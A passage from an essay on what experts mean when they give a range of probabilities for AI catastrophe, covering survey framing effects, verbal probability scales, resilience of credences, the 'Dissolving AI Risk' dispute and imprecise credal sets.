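The quarter is an invented figure, but the Delphi results put an upper limit on the true one. In a second scenario, in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, the average for competitive dynamics was 7 percent. Answers to that question can't have moved more than 35 percent of the way towards an even split, because a shift of that size would have produced an average of 7 percent even if every expert had thought a catastrophe impossible.

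The pull toward 20 percent would also affect some results more than others. If it moved each answer a quarter of the way there, a reported 10 percent would correspond to a credence of 6.7 percent, so several of the 18 risks might fall below the 10 percent line. The 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities is already close to 20, so the underlying credence would be only slightly higher, at 22 percent. Because the pull squeezes answers together, the experts would also think precautions reduce risk more than their answers show. Precautions cut the reported figure for dangerous capabilities by about 10 points, which would reflect a drop of about 13 points in what the experts believed.

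In discussing the study's limitations, Saeri and colleagues say that framing effects in general may have influenced the answers, but they don't discuss partition dependence. They chose five levels to keep the task manageable. The confidence intervals don't account for a bias that all experts share, because it would shift the whole interval. A good test would be to give half of a future panel five levels and the other half three or eight. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the 10 percent comes from the survey's format.

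What an estimate means also depends on how the survey defined its categories. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to classify an outcome by the highest level that any type of harm would reach. More than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or a global loss of privacy each counted as catastrophic, so an expert who expected total surveillance and no deaths would have been right to put points in that category. When six experts tested the survey, the financial threshold was $10 billion, which some risks already exceed every year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion, which left a $50 billion loss in neither the "severe" nor the "catastrophic" category.

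Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to these definitions could push individual risks across the 10 percent line, which they intended only as a reference level for comparing risks. MIT's public summary page lists "18 of 24" as the first takeaway, without that warning. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. If a headline combined the two as "0.01 to 21.5 percent", most of that range would come from the difference in definitions.

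### A share of votes reported as a probability

Sometimes a published report describes a different question from the one respondents answered, as happened in 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the panel behind the slow and rapid scenarios described earlier. The panel's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, following up another reader's point, showed that the experts had instead estimated what *percentage of LEAP panellists* would choose "rapid" in 2030.

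A share of votes and a probability can be far apart. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress has a 12 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 80 percent of panellists to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she expects is 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.15, or about 23 percent. Ben and Chloe reach the same answer from very different beliefs:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
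|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12% | 80% | 15% | 23% |
| Ben | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |
| Chloe | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |

The difference affects the estimated risk of a catastrophe. The panel's median risks for 2100 are 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. With those medians, Chloe's overall figure would be 2 percent, Ana's 3 percent and Ben's 5.2 percent. Anyone who read "23 percent" as a probability would assign all three 3.8 percent.

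The panellists may not have answered the question they were asked. The description of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the survey was asking, and at least one respondent later admitted to misreading it. The best answer also depended on the scoring rule, and few people would work out how in the middle of a long survey. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so Ana should give her average of 23 percent. If it penalised the absolute error, she should give 15 percent, the share she expects in the more likely case.

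The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and pointed out that the report's main findings rested on other evidence. It had asked about votes so that it could score the forecasts, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how many panellists say it was. Those are fair replies, and the error affected only one of 18 questions. But a survey can ask for both the expected share of votes and the probability of rapid progress, as titotal suggests, so that nobody has to guess one from the other.

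### Words in place of numbers

Experts who distrust numbers often use words, and readers then convert the words into numbers. In a 1951 report, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had been deputy head of the office that produced the report, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

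Large organisations have since tried to fix what such words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has one official scale, and the US intelligence agencies have another:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

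The imagined expert's whole range fits inside the IPCC's "unlikely". On the American scale, 10 percent is "very unlikely" and 25 percent is "unlikely". If an expert called an AI catastrophe "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, a reader couldn't tell from that word alone whether the safeguard was worth buying, because it covers probabilities on both sides of 15 percent. The safeguard would be worth buying if the expert used the American scale, where "unlikely" covers only probabilities above 15 percent.

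Readers do not always follow a published scale. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which people read sentences from IPCC reports and said what probabilities the terms conveyed. Their answers differed from the official meanings even when they had the definitions available, and varied with their views on global warming. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a repeat of the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers everywhere took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem.

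An error towards 50 percent exaggerates a small risk. If an AI company described a catastrophe as "very unlikely" and meant less than 10 percent, many readers would probably think the risk was larger than the company meant. The same readers would underestimate the chance of something "very likely". So even if every expert used the official terms correctly, a journalist who converted the terms back into percentages could produce a range that no expert had given.

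### Speaking to an audience

Experts also choose how wide to make a range. A range of 14 to 16 percent sounds more informative than one of 1 to 90 percent, but it is more likely to be wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) found that people often preferred a narrow estimate that just missed the true value to a wide one that contained it. An expert who knows this may offer a narrower range than the evidence supports.

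A bound can be even less informative. People with credences of 11 percent and 40 percent can both truthfully say "more than 10 percent". A speaker may choose a low bound to avoid sounding alarmist, or because 10 percent is enough to make the point. Social expectations also affect which probabilities sound small. In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, describing herself as an optimist before giving AI-caused extinction a chance of about 15 percent.

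Anonymous surveys such as the Delphi study reduce the pressure to please an audience. Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of the interval they give. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a study in natural resource management whose participants gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. The researchers then rescaled each interval to 80 percent confidence. They multiplied the distance from the best estimate to each bound by 80 and divided the result by the stated confidence percentage.

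Suppose two experts each estimate that there will be 15 serious AI incidents in some future year, with a range of 10 to 25, but one is 50 percent confident in the range and the other 95 percent. Rescaled to 80 percent confidence, the first range becomes 7 to 31 and the second about 11 to 23, so the same range had described quite different amounts of uncertainty. The rescaling assumes, for convenience, that a range's width grows in proportion to the confidence level, but it's better than treating the two ranges as equal.

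### Whether exact figures carry information

With so many sources of noise, any estimate finer than "unlikely" could be false precision. Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament about world politics. They rounded forecasts that people had made as exact percentages into broad groups, including the groups that US intelligence analysts use, and compared the accuracy of the original and rounded versions.

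Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the fine distinctions were not just noise. Suppose forecasters give one set of events a 7 percent chance and another an 18 percent chance, and the events happen exactly that often. Both figures count as "very unlikely" on the American scale, whose midpoint for that term is 12.5 percent. Replacing both with 12.5 percent raises the average squared error by 0.055², or about 0.003. That loss is small for one forecast but adds up over thousands, and rounding 18 percent down to 12.5 could reverse a decision that depends on whether the probability exceeds 15 percent. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding, as we'd expect if their distinctions contained the most information.

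The result didn't depend on a few forecasts near 0 or 100 percent, or on questions that were about to close. It's good evidence against rounding a skilled forecaster's numbers just because they look too exact, and it also counts against replacing them with words.

But the questions in that tournament were about events within about a year, and the forecasters could learn from how earlier ones turned out. Nobody gets that kind of practice with catastrophes that may happen by 2100. The government deciding on the 15-unit safeguard would need an expert who can tell a 14 percent chance of AI catastrophe from a 16 percent chance, and there is no evidence yet that anyone can.

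## A range as uncertainty about a probability

When "between 10 and 25 percent" expresses *second-order uncertainty*, the expert has a probability distribution over the probability itself. They might think every value in the range is equally likely, or put most of the weight on values near 15 percent.

An expert can be unsure about a probability only if there is something to be unsure about, just as we can be unsure of a mountain's height because the mountain has one. But if a probability is only a degree of belief, as de Finetti held, the expert seems to be unsure how strongly they themselves believe that a catastrophe will happen.

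### What the unknown probability could be

Uncertainty about a probability is easiest to understand when the probability is a physical chance. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper from 1987, the philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013) imagines a die that somebody may have loaded. Each way of loading it gives the six faces definite long-run frequencies, which are facts about the die, and a gambler can be more confident in one loading than in another.

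AI catastrophe is a single case with no long-run frequency, and it probably doesn't have a chance of this sort. If the laws of physics fix the future, the chance is already 0 or 1. If they don't, the chance shifts with every decision people make about AI, and no known law gives its current value. Some of the unknowns do resemble the loading of a die. For example, the difficulty of *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) may be a fact that nobody has discovered yet. But that difficulty isn't itself a chance of catastrophe, because the outcome also depends on what people do.

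The unknown probability could instead be the output of a model whose inputs the expert isn't sure of. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, illustrates this with an example of de Finetti's. A football fan won't name a single probability that the team will win, because the team's chances depend on whether the star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players get a bonus. Pearl assigns a probability of winning to each of the eight combinations, from 40 to 70 percent, and weights each by how likely that combination is. The average is 53 percent. The fan's range of 40 to 70 percent comes from uncertainty about these three conditions, and explaining it doesn't require a special kind of probability.

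An AI expert can do the same, but the width of the range depends on which unknowns they include. Here is one expert, whose credence is 17.5 percent throughout:

| What the expert treats as unknown | Possible probabilities of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% |
| Whether alignment is easy or hard | 10% or 25% |
| That, and whether governments cooperate | 4%, 10%, 16% or 40% |
| Everything that settles the outcome | 0% or 100% |

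(The values in the second and third rows are equally likely.) De Finetti knew that a clever choice of unknowns could produce any spread. Pearl tries to limit the choice by ruling out the event's consequences. If a hidden bell will ring only when a coin lands heads, hearing it would tell us the coin landed heads, but the bell's existence doesn't make anyone less confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent. Pearl's restriction seems right, but an expert still has to decide which causes to list. Without the list, a reader can't tell whether a wide range means deep ignorance or just a detailed model.

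A third possibility is that the range covers where the expert expects their credence to be after more thought. "Between 10 and 25 percent" would then mean something like "if I studied this for a month, I'd probably end up in that range". This reading suits AI catastrophe best because the expert could do the month's work and see whether they were right. They only need to say how much work they have in mind.

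The expert might also mean the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign given the expert's evidence. The reasoner must have only that evidence, because one who knew everything would assign 0 or 100%. If Jaynes was right that the same information should lead everyone to the same probability, an expert can be unsure of that probability, as a student can be unsure of the answer to a hard sum. De Finetti disagreed, and on his view there is no single answer for the expert to be unsure about.

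### Why only the mean counts for a single choice

Whatever the unknown probability is, its spread makes no difference to a single choice about a single event. Suppose it could be p₁, p₂ and so on, and the expert gives these values the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1. By the law of total probability, the expert's credence is the mean:

P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = m

Now take any act, and say it is worth A if the catastrophe happens and B if it doesn't. If the true value were pᵢ, the act's expected utility would be pᵢA + (1 − pᵢ)B. Averaging that over the weights gives:

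Σ wᵢ[pᵢA + (1 − pᵢ)B] = mA + (1 − m)B

Only the mean affects how an expert should rank acts, so two experts with the same mean must rank every act the same way, even if one is sure of 17.5 percent and the other is torn between 10 and 25 percent. Kyburg adds that a cunning bettor could take advantage of anyone whose credence differed from the mean. For the same reason, no single bet can reveal the spread. As Pearl observes, someone with no idea which way a suspect coin is biased has to bet as if it were fair.

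The proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and can't learn anything before choosing. Some theorists reject the first assumption. The smooth ambiguity model, for instance, assigns a lower value to acts whose expected utility varies a lot with the unknown probability.

The mean depends on how the expert spreads the weight across the range. An even spread from 10 to 25 percent has a mean of 17.5 percent. An expert who thinks in ratios might instead spread the weight evenly in logarithms, so that a value between 10 and 12.5 percent is as likely as one between 20 and 25 percent. The mean is then (0.25 − 0.10) / ln(0.25/0.10), or 16.4 percent, and the median is the geometric midpoint, √(0.10 × 0.25), or 15.8 percent.

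All three figures are above 15 percent, so the government should buy the 15-unit safeguard from the earlier example. If the safeguard cost 17 units, the decision would depend on the shape of the spread. The three figures differ much more for wider ranges. For "0.1 to 50 percent", the mean is 25 percent with the even spread and 8 percent with the logarithmic spread, and the geometric midpoint is 2.2 percent.

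### When the spread matters

The spread starts to matter when two events depend on the same unknown. Suppose two companies each build a powerful AI system, and each system has the same unknown chance of escaping human control, either 10 or 25 percent with equal probability. Once we fix that chance, the two escapes are independent. The probability that both systems escape is:

½ × 0.10² + ½ × 0.25² = 3.6 percent

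Squaring the mean of 17.5 percent gives only 3.1 percent. The mean of the squared chance is higher by the variance of the unknown chance, so the gap grows with the spread. A government that relied on two defences with the same unknown failure rate would overestimate its protection if it squared the mean failure rate.

Uncertainty about a shared escape rate can also make some outcomes less likely. With ten companies instead of two, the probability that at least one system escapes is about 80 percent, whereas treating 17.5 percent as the known rate for all ten would give 85 percent. The probability is lower because escapes that share a cause tend to happen together, which makes it more likely that none happen.

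The spread also affects how an expert learns from new evidence. If the first company's system escapes, that is evidence for the higher rate, and the probability that the second company's system escapes rises from 17.5 to 20.7 percent. An expert who had been certain of the 17.5 percent rate wouldn't change their estimate.

### Resilience

Those two experts differ in *resilience*, which is how little a credence would move in response to new evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the idea in the 1970s. James Joyce, another philosopher, later used it to distinguish the balance of the evidence from the amount. The balance determines how high a credence should be, while the amount mainly affects how stable it is.

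Pearl gives the example of a faulty machine that makes coins, of which 49 percent have two heads, 49 percent have two tails and 2 percent are fair. Before anyone tosses one of these coins, the probability of heads is 50 percent. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 99 percent. If the second toss then lands tails, the coin must be fair, so the probability returns to 50 percent, but now further tosses can't change it.

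There is a rule about how credences may be expected to move. Today's credence must equal the average of the credences you expect to have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each one. This is the law of total probability again, with possible findings in place of possible probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(finding) × P(catastrophe, given finding)

The rule applies to people who expect to learn and reason properly, not to people who expect to forget things or be brainwashed. If an expert thinks a month of study would take them to either 10 or 25 percent, with equal probability, their credence now should be 17.5 percent. If they say it is 12 percent, they must think the study has only about a 13 percent chance of taking them to 25. If they are sure they'll end up at 25 percent, their credence should already be 25 percent.

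For example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith called the figure "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 added a note that it had risen above 10 percent.

The rule allows an estimate to double in about a year. Someone whose estimate is 5 percent can give at most an even chance that it will be 10 percent or more on a given later date, and only if it would otherwise fall to zero. If they give that a one-in-three chance, their estimate in the remaining cases must average no more than 2.5 percent. Carlsmith's update was a fault only if he could already see in 2021 that he was more likely to move up than the rule permits. Readers learned more from the number and the warning that it was unstable than they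 would have from the number alone.

### A best guess with its resilience

A range may be a poor way for an expert to convey resilience. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving a precise best guess and saying how far it might move. One example is a forecaster who puts the chance of famine in South Sudan at 12 percent and would expect that estimate to move by 6 percentage points after another five hours' work. The imagined expert could likewise say "17.5 percent, but a month's work would probably move me by about 7 points".

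This gives the government the mean it needs for a decision and shows whether more research is likely to change the answer. Lewis also points out that rounding errors carry through a calculation. If someone rounds 12 percent to 10, everything they multiply by it will be one-sixth too low. Over many forecasts, people can also check whether their credences moved about as much as they had predicted.

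Resilience statements can also be incoherent. Lewis's opening example is a best guess of 0.37 that an hour's thought might move up or down by a factor of two. If the guess is a probability and both moves are equally likely, the expected future credence is 0.46, which breaks the rule that it should equal the current credence. To keep it at 0.37, the forecaster would have to think halving twice as likely as doubling.

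A more serious problem is that the proposal assumes the expert has a best guess. An expert who says 17.5 percent may be unable to explain why they didn't say 16 or 19. Lewis would reply that unreliable final digits can still carry information on average, and the forecasting data described earlier support that, though only for near-term events. In the dementia survey, nearly half the respondents had a range in mind when they gave a single number. Some may have had a distribution over that range and could have worked out its mean. Others may have had only the range, and if pressed for a best guess would have given a number they didn't believe.

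### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Even when the expert has a full distribution, it's easy to summarise it with the wrong number. Carlsmith reached the 5 percent estimate by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
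3. It's much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates argued that people who multiply steps like these overestimate the danger. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at 15 percent and said it would change its plans if an argument brought that estimate below 3 percent. Bates surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk and asked them to assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The survey therefore left out Carlsmith's first step. It also added a step about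 whether people would deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the six answers together. The geometric mean of the results, which Bates calculated using odds, was about 1.6 percent. The arithmetic mean was about 9.65 percent.

A two-step example shows why the mean and median differ. Suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other's. The four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.25 and a median of 0.09. A high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at the other, because multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger. Three of the four products are therefore low, and the 0.81 pulls the mean above the median.

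Bates is right about this, and it explains how more than half the simulations could give a risk below 3 percent. But a government deciding whether to buy a safeguard needs the mean. In the two-step example, a catastrophe that destroys 100 units causes expected losses of 1, 9, 9 and 81 units in the four cases, or 25 on average, so the 15-unit safeguard is worth buying. A government that used the median would expect to lose only 9 units and would turn the safeguard down, because the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst case is.

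The case for geometric averages in the discussion of pooling applies to combining different people's overall opinions. Nobody holds the 5,000 simulated opinions, which Bates treats as worlds we might be living in, and a probability spread across possible worlds has to follow the law of total probability. In reply to readers who made this point, Bates mildly preferred the geometric mean but said that the distribution mattered more than any average. On that view, funders should make separate plans for low-risk and high-risk worlds and spend more on finding out which one we are in. This is sensible if they can find out before they have to choose, and the value of such information does depend on the spread, but it doesn't help if they have to choose today.

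The simulation has another weakness, which affects both averages. By picking each answer from a random person, it treats the steps as unrelated. In reality, someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think a rogue AI would be hard to stop. If the two steps in the example always had the same value, the product would be either 0.01 or 0.81, and the mean would be 0.41 instead of 0.25. At a reader's request, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, which keeps such links. The same survey can therefore support very different figures:

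| How to combine the survey answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average each step using odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each step arithmetically, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Mix answers at random, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Mix answers at random, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

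The second and third rows nearly match because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so the simulation adds almost nothing to the arithmetic mean. If the government gives each respondent's whole view equal weight, the figure it needs is 17.3 percent, close to the Future Fund's original 15 percent. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and those estimates averaged 23.2 percent. These results don't make 42 forum readers a reliable guide to AI risk, but they also don't show that multiplying steps had exaggerated it.

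### Savage's regress

An expert who gives a distribution over a probability can be asked how sure they are of that distribution. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this objection in 1954. If doubts about a probability require a second-order probability, doubts about the second-order probability require a third-order one, and the sequence seems to have no end. Savage also saw that the mean of the second-order distribution would serve the same purpose as the original probability, so the extra layer wouldn't solve the problem it was meant to solve. He accepted that people feel surer of some probabilities than others. According to Kyburg, he thought this feeling was useful only for deciding which probabilities to revise when a set of credences turned out to be incoherent.

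One answer is that the extra levels do no harm. Each can be averaged away like the one below it, so a person with probabilities at every level still ends up with one credence. Another answer is that the higher levels follow from probabilities the person has already assigned. In Pearl's football example, once the fan has put probabilities on the suspension, the rain, the bonus and the result, those probabilities determine the spread, and there is no further distribution to be unsure of. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) derives higher-order probabilities mathematically in this way, entirely from the original model, as conditional expectations.

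Both answers work only if the expert can supply precise weights somewhere. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why anyone should be certain of a distribution when they aren't certain of the probability it describes. It also notes that a small error in the weights can change a decision, as can a small error in the probability.

This can easily happen with the safeguard, which, as with the slow and fast scenarios earlier, is worth buying only if the weight on 25 percent is more than one in three. An expert who can't say whether that weight is 30 or 40 percent has a credence somewhere between 14.5 and 16 percent, a range that includes the break-even point of 15 percent. They could assign probabilities to the possible weights, but if they have no more reason to trust those probabilities, they are making up numbers to get an answer.

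## A range as an imprecise credence

An expert who can't honestly supply weights can leave them out. Philosophers then represent the expert's belief with a credal set, which is a set of probability functions that each give an exact probability to every claim the expert has considered. One function might give AI catastrophe 10 percent, another 14 and another 25. The expert doesn't judge any of these functions more likely to be right than another, and doesn't judge them equally likely either.

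A claim's *lower probability* is the smallest probability that any function in the set assigns to it, and its *upper probability* is the largest. If an AI catastrophe has a lower probability of 10 percent and an upper probability of 25 percent, then avoiding a catastrophe has a lower probability of 75 percent and an upper probability of 90 percent, because each function's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 100 percent.

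The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion about everything. The expert has a view only where all the members agree. They all think a catastrophe is less likely than a coin landing heads, so the expert thinks so too. But they disagree about whether it's less likely than rolling a six with a fair die (about 17 percent), so the expert has no view on that comparison.

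### Why a credal set has no average

Unlike a second-order distribution, a credal set puts no weights on the possible probabilities, so it has no mean.

Replacing the range with its midpoint adds weights that the expert declined to give. The midpoint also depends on whether the range is written as probabilities or odds. Halfway between 10 and 25 percent is 17.5 percent. As odds, the endpoints are 1/9 and 1/3, and halfway between them is 2/9, or a probability of 18.2 percent. A safeguard that cost $18 and prevented a loss of $100 would be worth having at 18.2 percent but not at 17.5 percent.

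### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley, who developed the most complete theory of imprecise probability, replaced de Finetti's single price for a ticket with two prices. Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that the lower probability is the upper limit of what the person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lower limit of what they would sell it for. The imagined expert would buy a £1 ticket on catastrophe at any price below 10 pence and sell one at any price above 25 pence. An expert with a precise credence of 17.5 percent would buy at 17 pence and sell at 18.

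The two prices still must not allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the expert would pay up to 10 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a catastrophe, and up to 95 pence for one that pays £1 if there isn't. The expert could then spend 105 pence on both tickets and get back only £1.

Walley's theory also requires the expert to set each price in light of the others. Selling a catastrophe ticket at 25 pence is equivalent to buying a no-catastrophe ticket at 75 pence, because both gain 25 pence if there is no catastrophe and lose 75 if there is one. An expert who would sell the catastrophe ticket at 25 pence but pay at most 60 pence for the no-catastrophe ticket isn't sure to lose money, but their prices are inconsistent. Prices that pass both tests are coherent, even if there is a gap between the buying and selling prices. So a Dutch book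 argument can show that credences must be consistent, but not that they must be precise.

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that we learn little about people's beliefs from such prices, because somebody might refuse every bet except at very good odds. People may also suspect that anyone who offers a bet knows something they don't. Both are objections to measuring an imprecise credence by a person's actual bets. They are weaker objections to defining it by these prices, if we ask which trades the expert would think fair, as Howson and Urbach do for precise credences.

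### How a range comes from missing comparisons

People have opinions about which things are more likely than others, even though nobody consciously stores a set of probability functions. These opinions can produce a range without anyone choosing its ends.

Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives the example of a football match that the home team can win, draw or lose. Someone judges that the team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. Given these three judgements, the probability of a win can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1/2, that of a draw from 1/4 to 1/2, and that of a loss from 0 to 1/3.

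These ranges contain less information than the judgements behind them. They allow a probability of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw, even though the person judged a win at least as likely as a draw. Under the original judgements, a bet that gains £1 on a win and loses £1 on a draw never has a negative expected value, but someone who knew only the ranges would have to allow for an expected loss of about 17 pence.

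The same can happen with AI risk. Suppose the imagined expert thinks a catastrophe would come from either an AI takeover or people misusing AI, but not both, and that a takeover is at least as likely as misuse. If the total is 10 to 25 percent, the chance of a takeover could be anywhere from 5 to 25 percent and the chance of misuse anywhere from 0 to 12.5 percent. Every function in the set makes a takeover at least as likely as misuse, but an official who saw only the two ranges couldn't tell, because they overlap. The official should therefore also ask the expert how the two dangers compare.

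A range can also appear when an expert has precise credences but doesn't know how two events are connected. Say an expert gives a 25 percent chance that somebody builds an AI system that tries to seize power, and an 85 percent chance that society's defences are too weak to stop one. A catastrophe requires both. The probability of both can't be higher than 25 percent, the smaller of the two figures. It can't be lower than 10 percent, because the two figures add up to 110 percent and so must overlap by at least 10:

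max(0, 0.25 + 0.85 − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(0.25, 0.85)

If the two events were independent, the answer would be 21 percent. But an expert who doesn't know whether they are independent has no reason to pick that figure and can truthfully say "between 10 and 25 percent".

A theorem supports the step from comparisons to sets. The usual theory assumes that a rational person can always say which of two events is more likely, or that they are equally likely. The philosopher Richard Bradley drops that assumption in *Imprecise Bayesianism* (2017). His theorem applies to a person whose comparisons may be incomplete but are consistent. For example, if they judge A at least as likely as B, and B at least as likely as C, they must judge A at least as likely as C. It must also be possible to fill in the missing comparisons without contradicting the existing ones.

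Given these and some more technical conditions, there is a set of probability functions that matches the person's judgements exactly. The person judges A at least as likely as B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B. Roughly, the set contains one function for each consistent way of filling in the gaps in the person's judgements. If there are no gaps, the set contains a single function, which is an ordinary precise credence.

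The theorem shows that a person who leaves gaps can still reason consistently and that a credal set describes their beliefs, though it doesn't show that anyone ought to leave gaps.

### The sweetening test

The imagined expert might be unable to say whether an AI catastrophe this century is more or less likely than winning a lottery with a 17 percent chance. They may think the two are equally likely, or they may have no ranking at all.

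We can find out by raising the lottery's chance of winning from 17 to 18 percent. Philosophers call a small improvement like this *sweetening*. If the expert thought a catastrophe exactly as likely as winning the original lottery, they must now think winning is more likely. If their credence is imprecise, some functions in the set give catastrophe more than 18 percent and others give it less than 17, so they still can't rank the two.

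| Lottery's chance of winning | Expert with a credence of exactly 17% | Expert with a credal set from 10% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Catastrophe more likely | Catastrophe more likely |
| 17% | Equally likely | No ranking |
| 18% | Lottery win more likely | No ranking |
| 26% | Lottery win more likely | Lottery win more likely |

Having no ranking between two events is different from judging them equally likely. If a catastrophe were exactly as likely as a 17 percent event and as an 18 percent event, those two events would be equally likely, which they aren't.

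Some economists and psychologists reply that choices reveal a ranking anyway. An expert forced to choose between a ticket on catastrophe and a lottery ticket will take one, and we can say they preferred it. But the expert may have no reason for choosing that ticket over the other. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes someone who has decided that two options are equally good from someone who hasn't decided how they compare. Slightly improving one option, known as sweetening, reveals the difference, because it is enough to break a tie but may leave an undecided person still undecided.

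A difference of one percentage point makes the test demanding, though, because an expert with a precise credence of 17.5 percent might not know that credence exactly enough to rank a catastrophe against either lottery. Lotteries at 12 and 22 percent would better distinguish the two experts, since the one with the precise credence could probably rank a catastrophe against both, while the one with the credal set could rank it against neither.

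### The argument from evidence

So far, imprecise credences are a possible state of mind. Their defenders also think they are often the right one. The argument has three premises:

1. A belief should reflect how much evidence there is and how specific it is, as well as which way it points.
2. The evidence about AI catastrophe is thin and unspecific.
3. With evidence like that, settling on one number adds a choice that the evidence doesn't support.

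If all three are true, an expert on AI risk should at least be free to have an imprecise credence. Some defenders go further and say a precise one would be a mistake.

**Matching the evidence.** The philosopher James Joyce gives the main defence of the first premise. A precise credence in heads would be 50 percent both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin about which we know nothing. Joyce thinks the credence for the second coin should be a range, because our evidence is compatible with any bias. Elga, who argues against imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* because of how someone who holds them would handle a series of bets, quotes Joyce's view that they are "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

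Someone who prefers precise credences can answer that resilience already captures the difference, since only the credence about the well-tested coin is resilient. Resilience does describe the difference well, but it can't explain why many people would rather bet on the well-tested coin. An expected-utility maximiser with a credence of 50 percent for each coin should be indifferent between the bets.

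The economist Daniel Ellsberg made the problem more exact in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, so if they maximise expected utility, they must think red is more likely than blue. The same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", so by the same reasoning they must think blue is more likely than red. No precise credences, however resilient, fit both choices. A credal set that gives red exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3 can fit them when combined with a cautious decision rule. Some experiments have found these choices less common than economists once thought, and people who make them may just suspect a trick. So the urn is better evidence that imprecise credences are intelligible than that they are correct.

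However, the width of a range doesn't measure the amount of evidence. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails. We have more evidence than before they spoke, but the conflict may justify a wide range. Similarly, an expert could read hundreds of careful papers on AI risk and still be undecided between 10 and 25 percent. New evidence can even widen a range, which is called dilation. The premise is more plausible if limited to the claim that unspecific or conflicting evidence can justify a range.

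The lack of past cases and the reference class problem both support the second premise, that the evidence about AI is like this. But exact forecasts were more accurate than rounded ones in the world-politics tournament, so even unclear evidence can support fine distinctions between probabilities.

But that tournament covered only near-term events. The premise also allows the evidence to have some value, since an expert who says "10 to 25 percent" has ruled out 85 percent of the scale.

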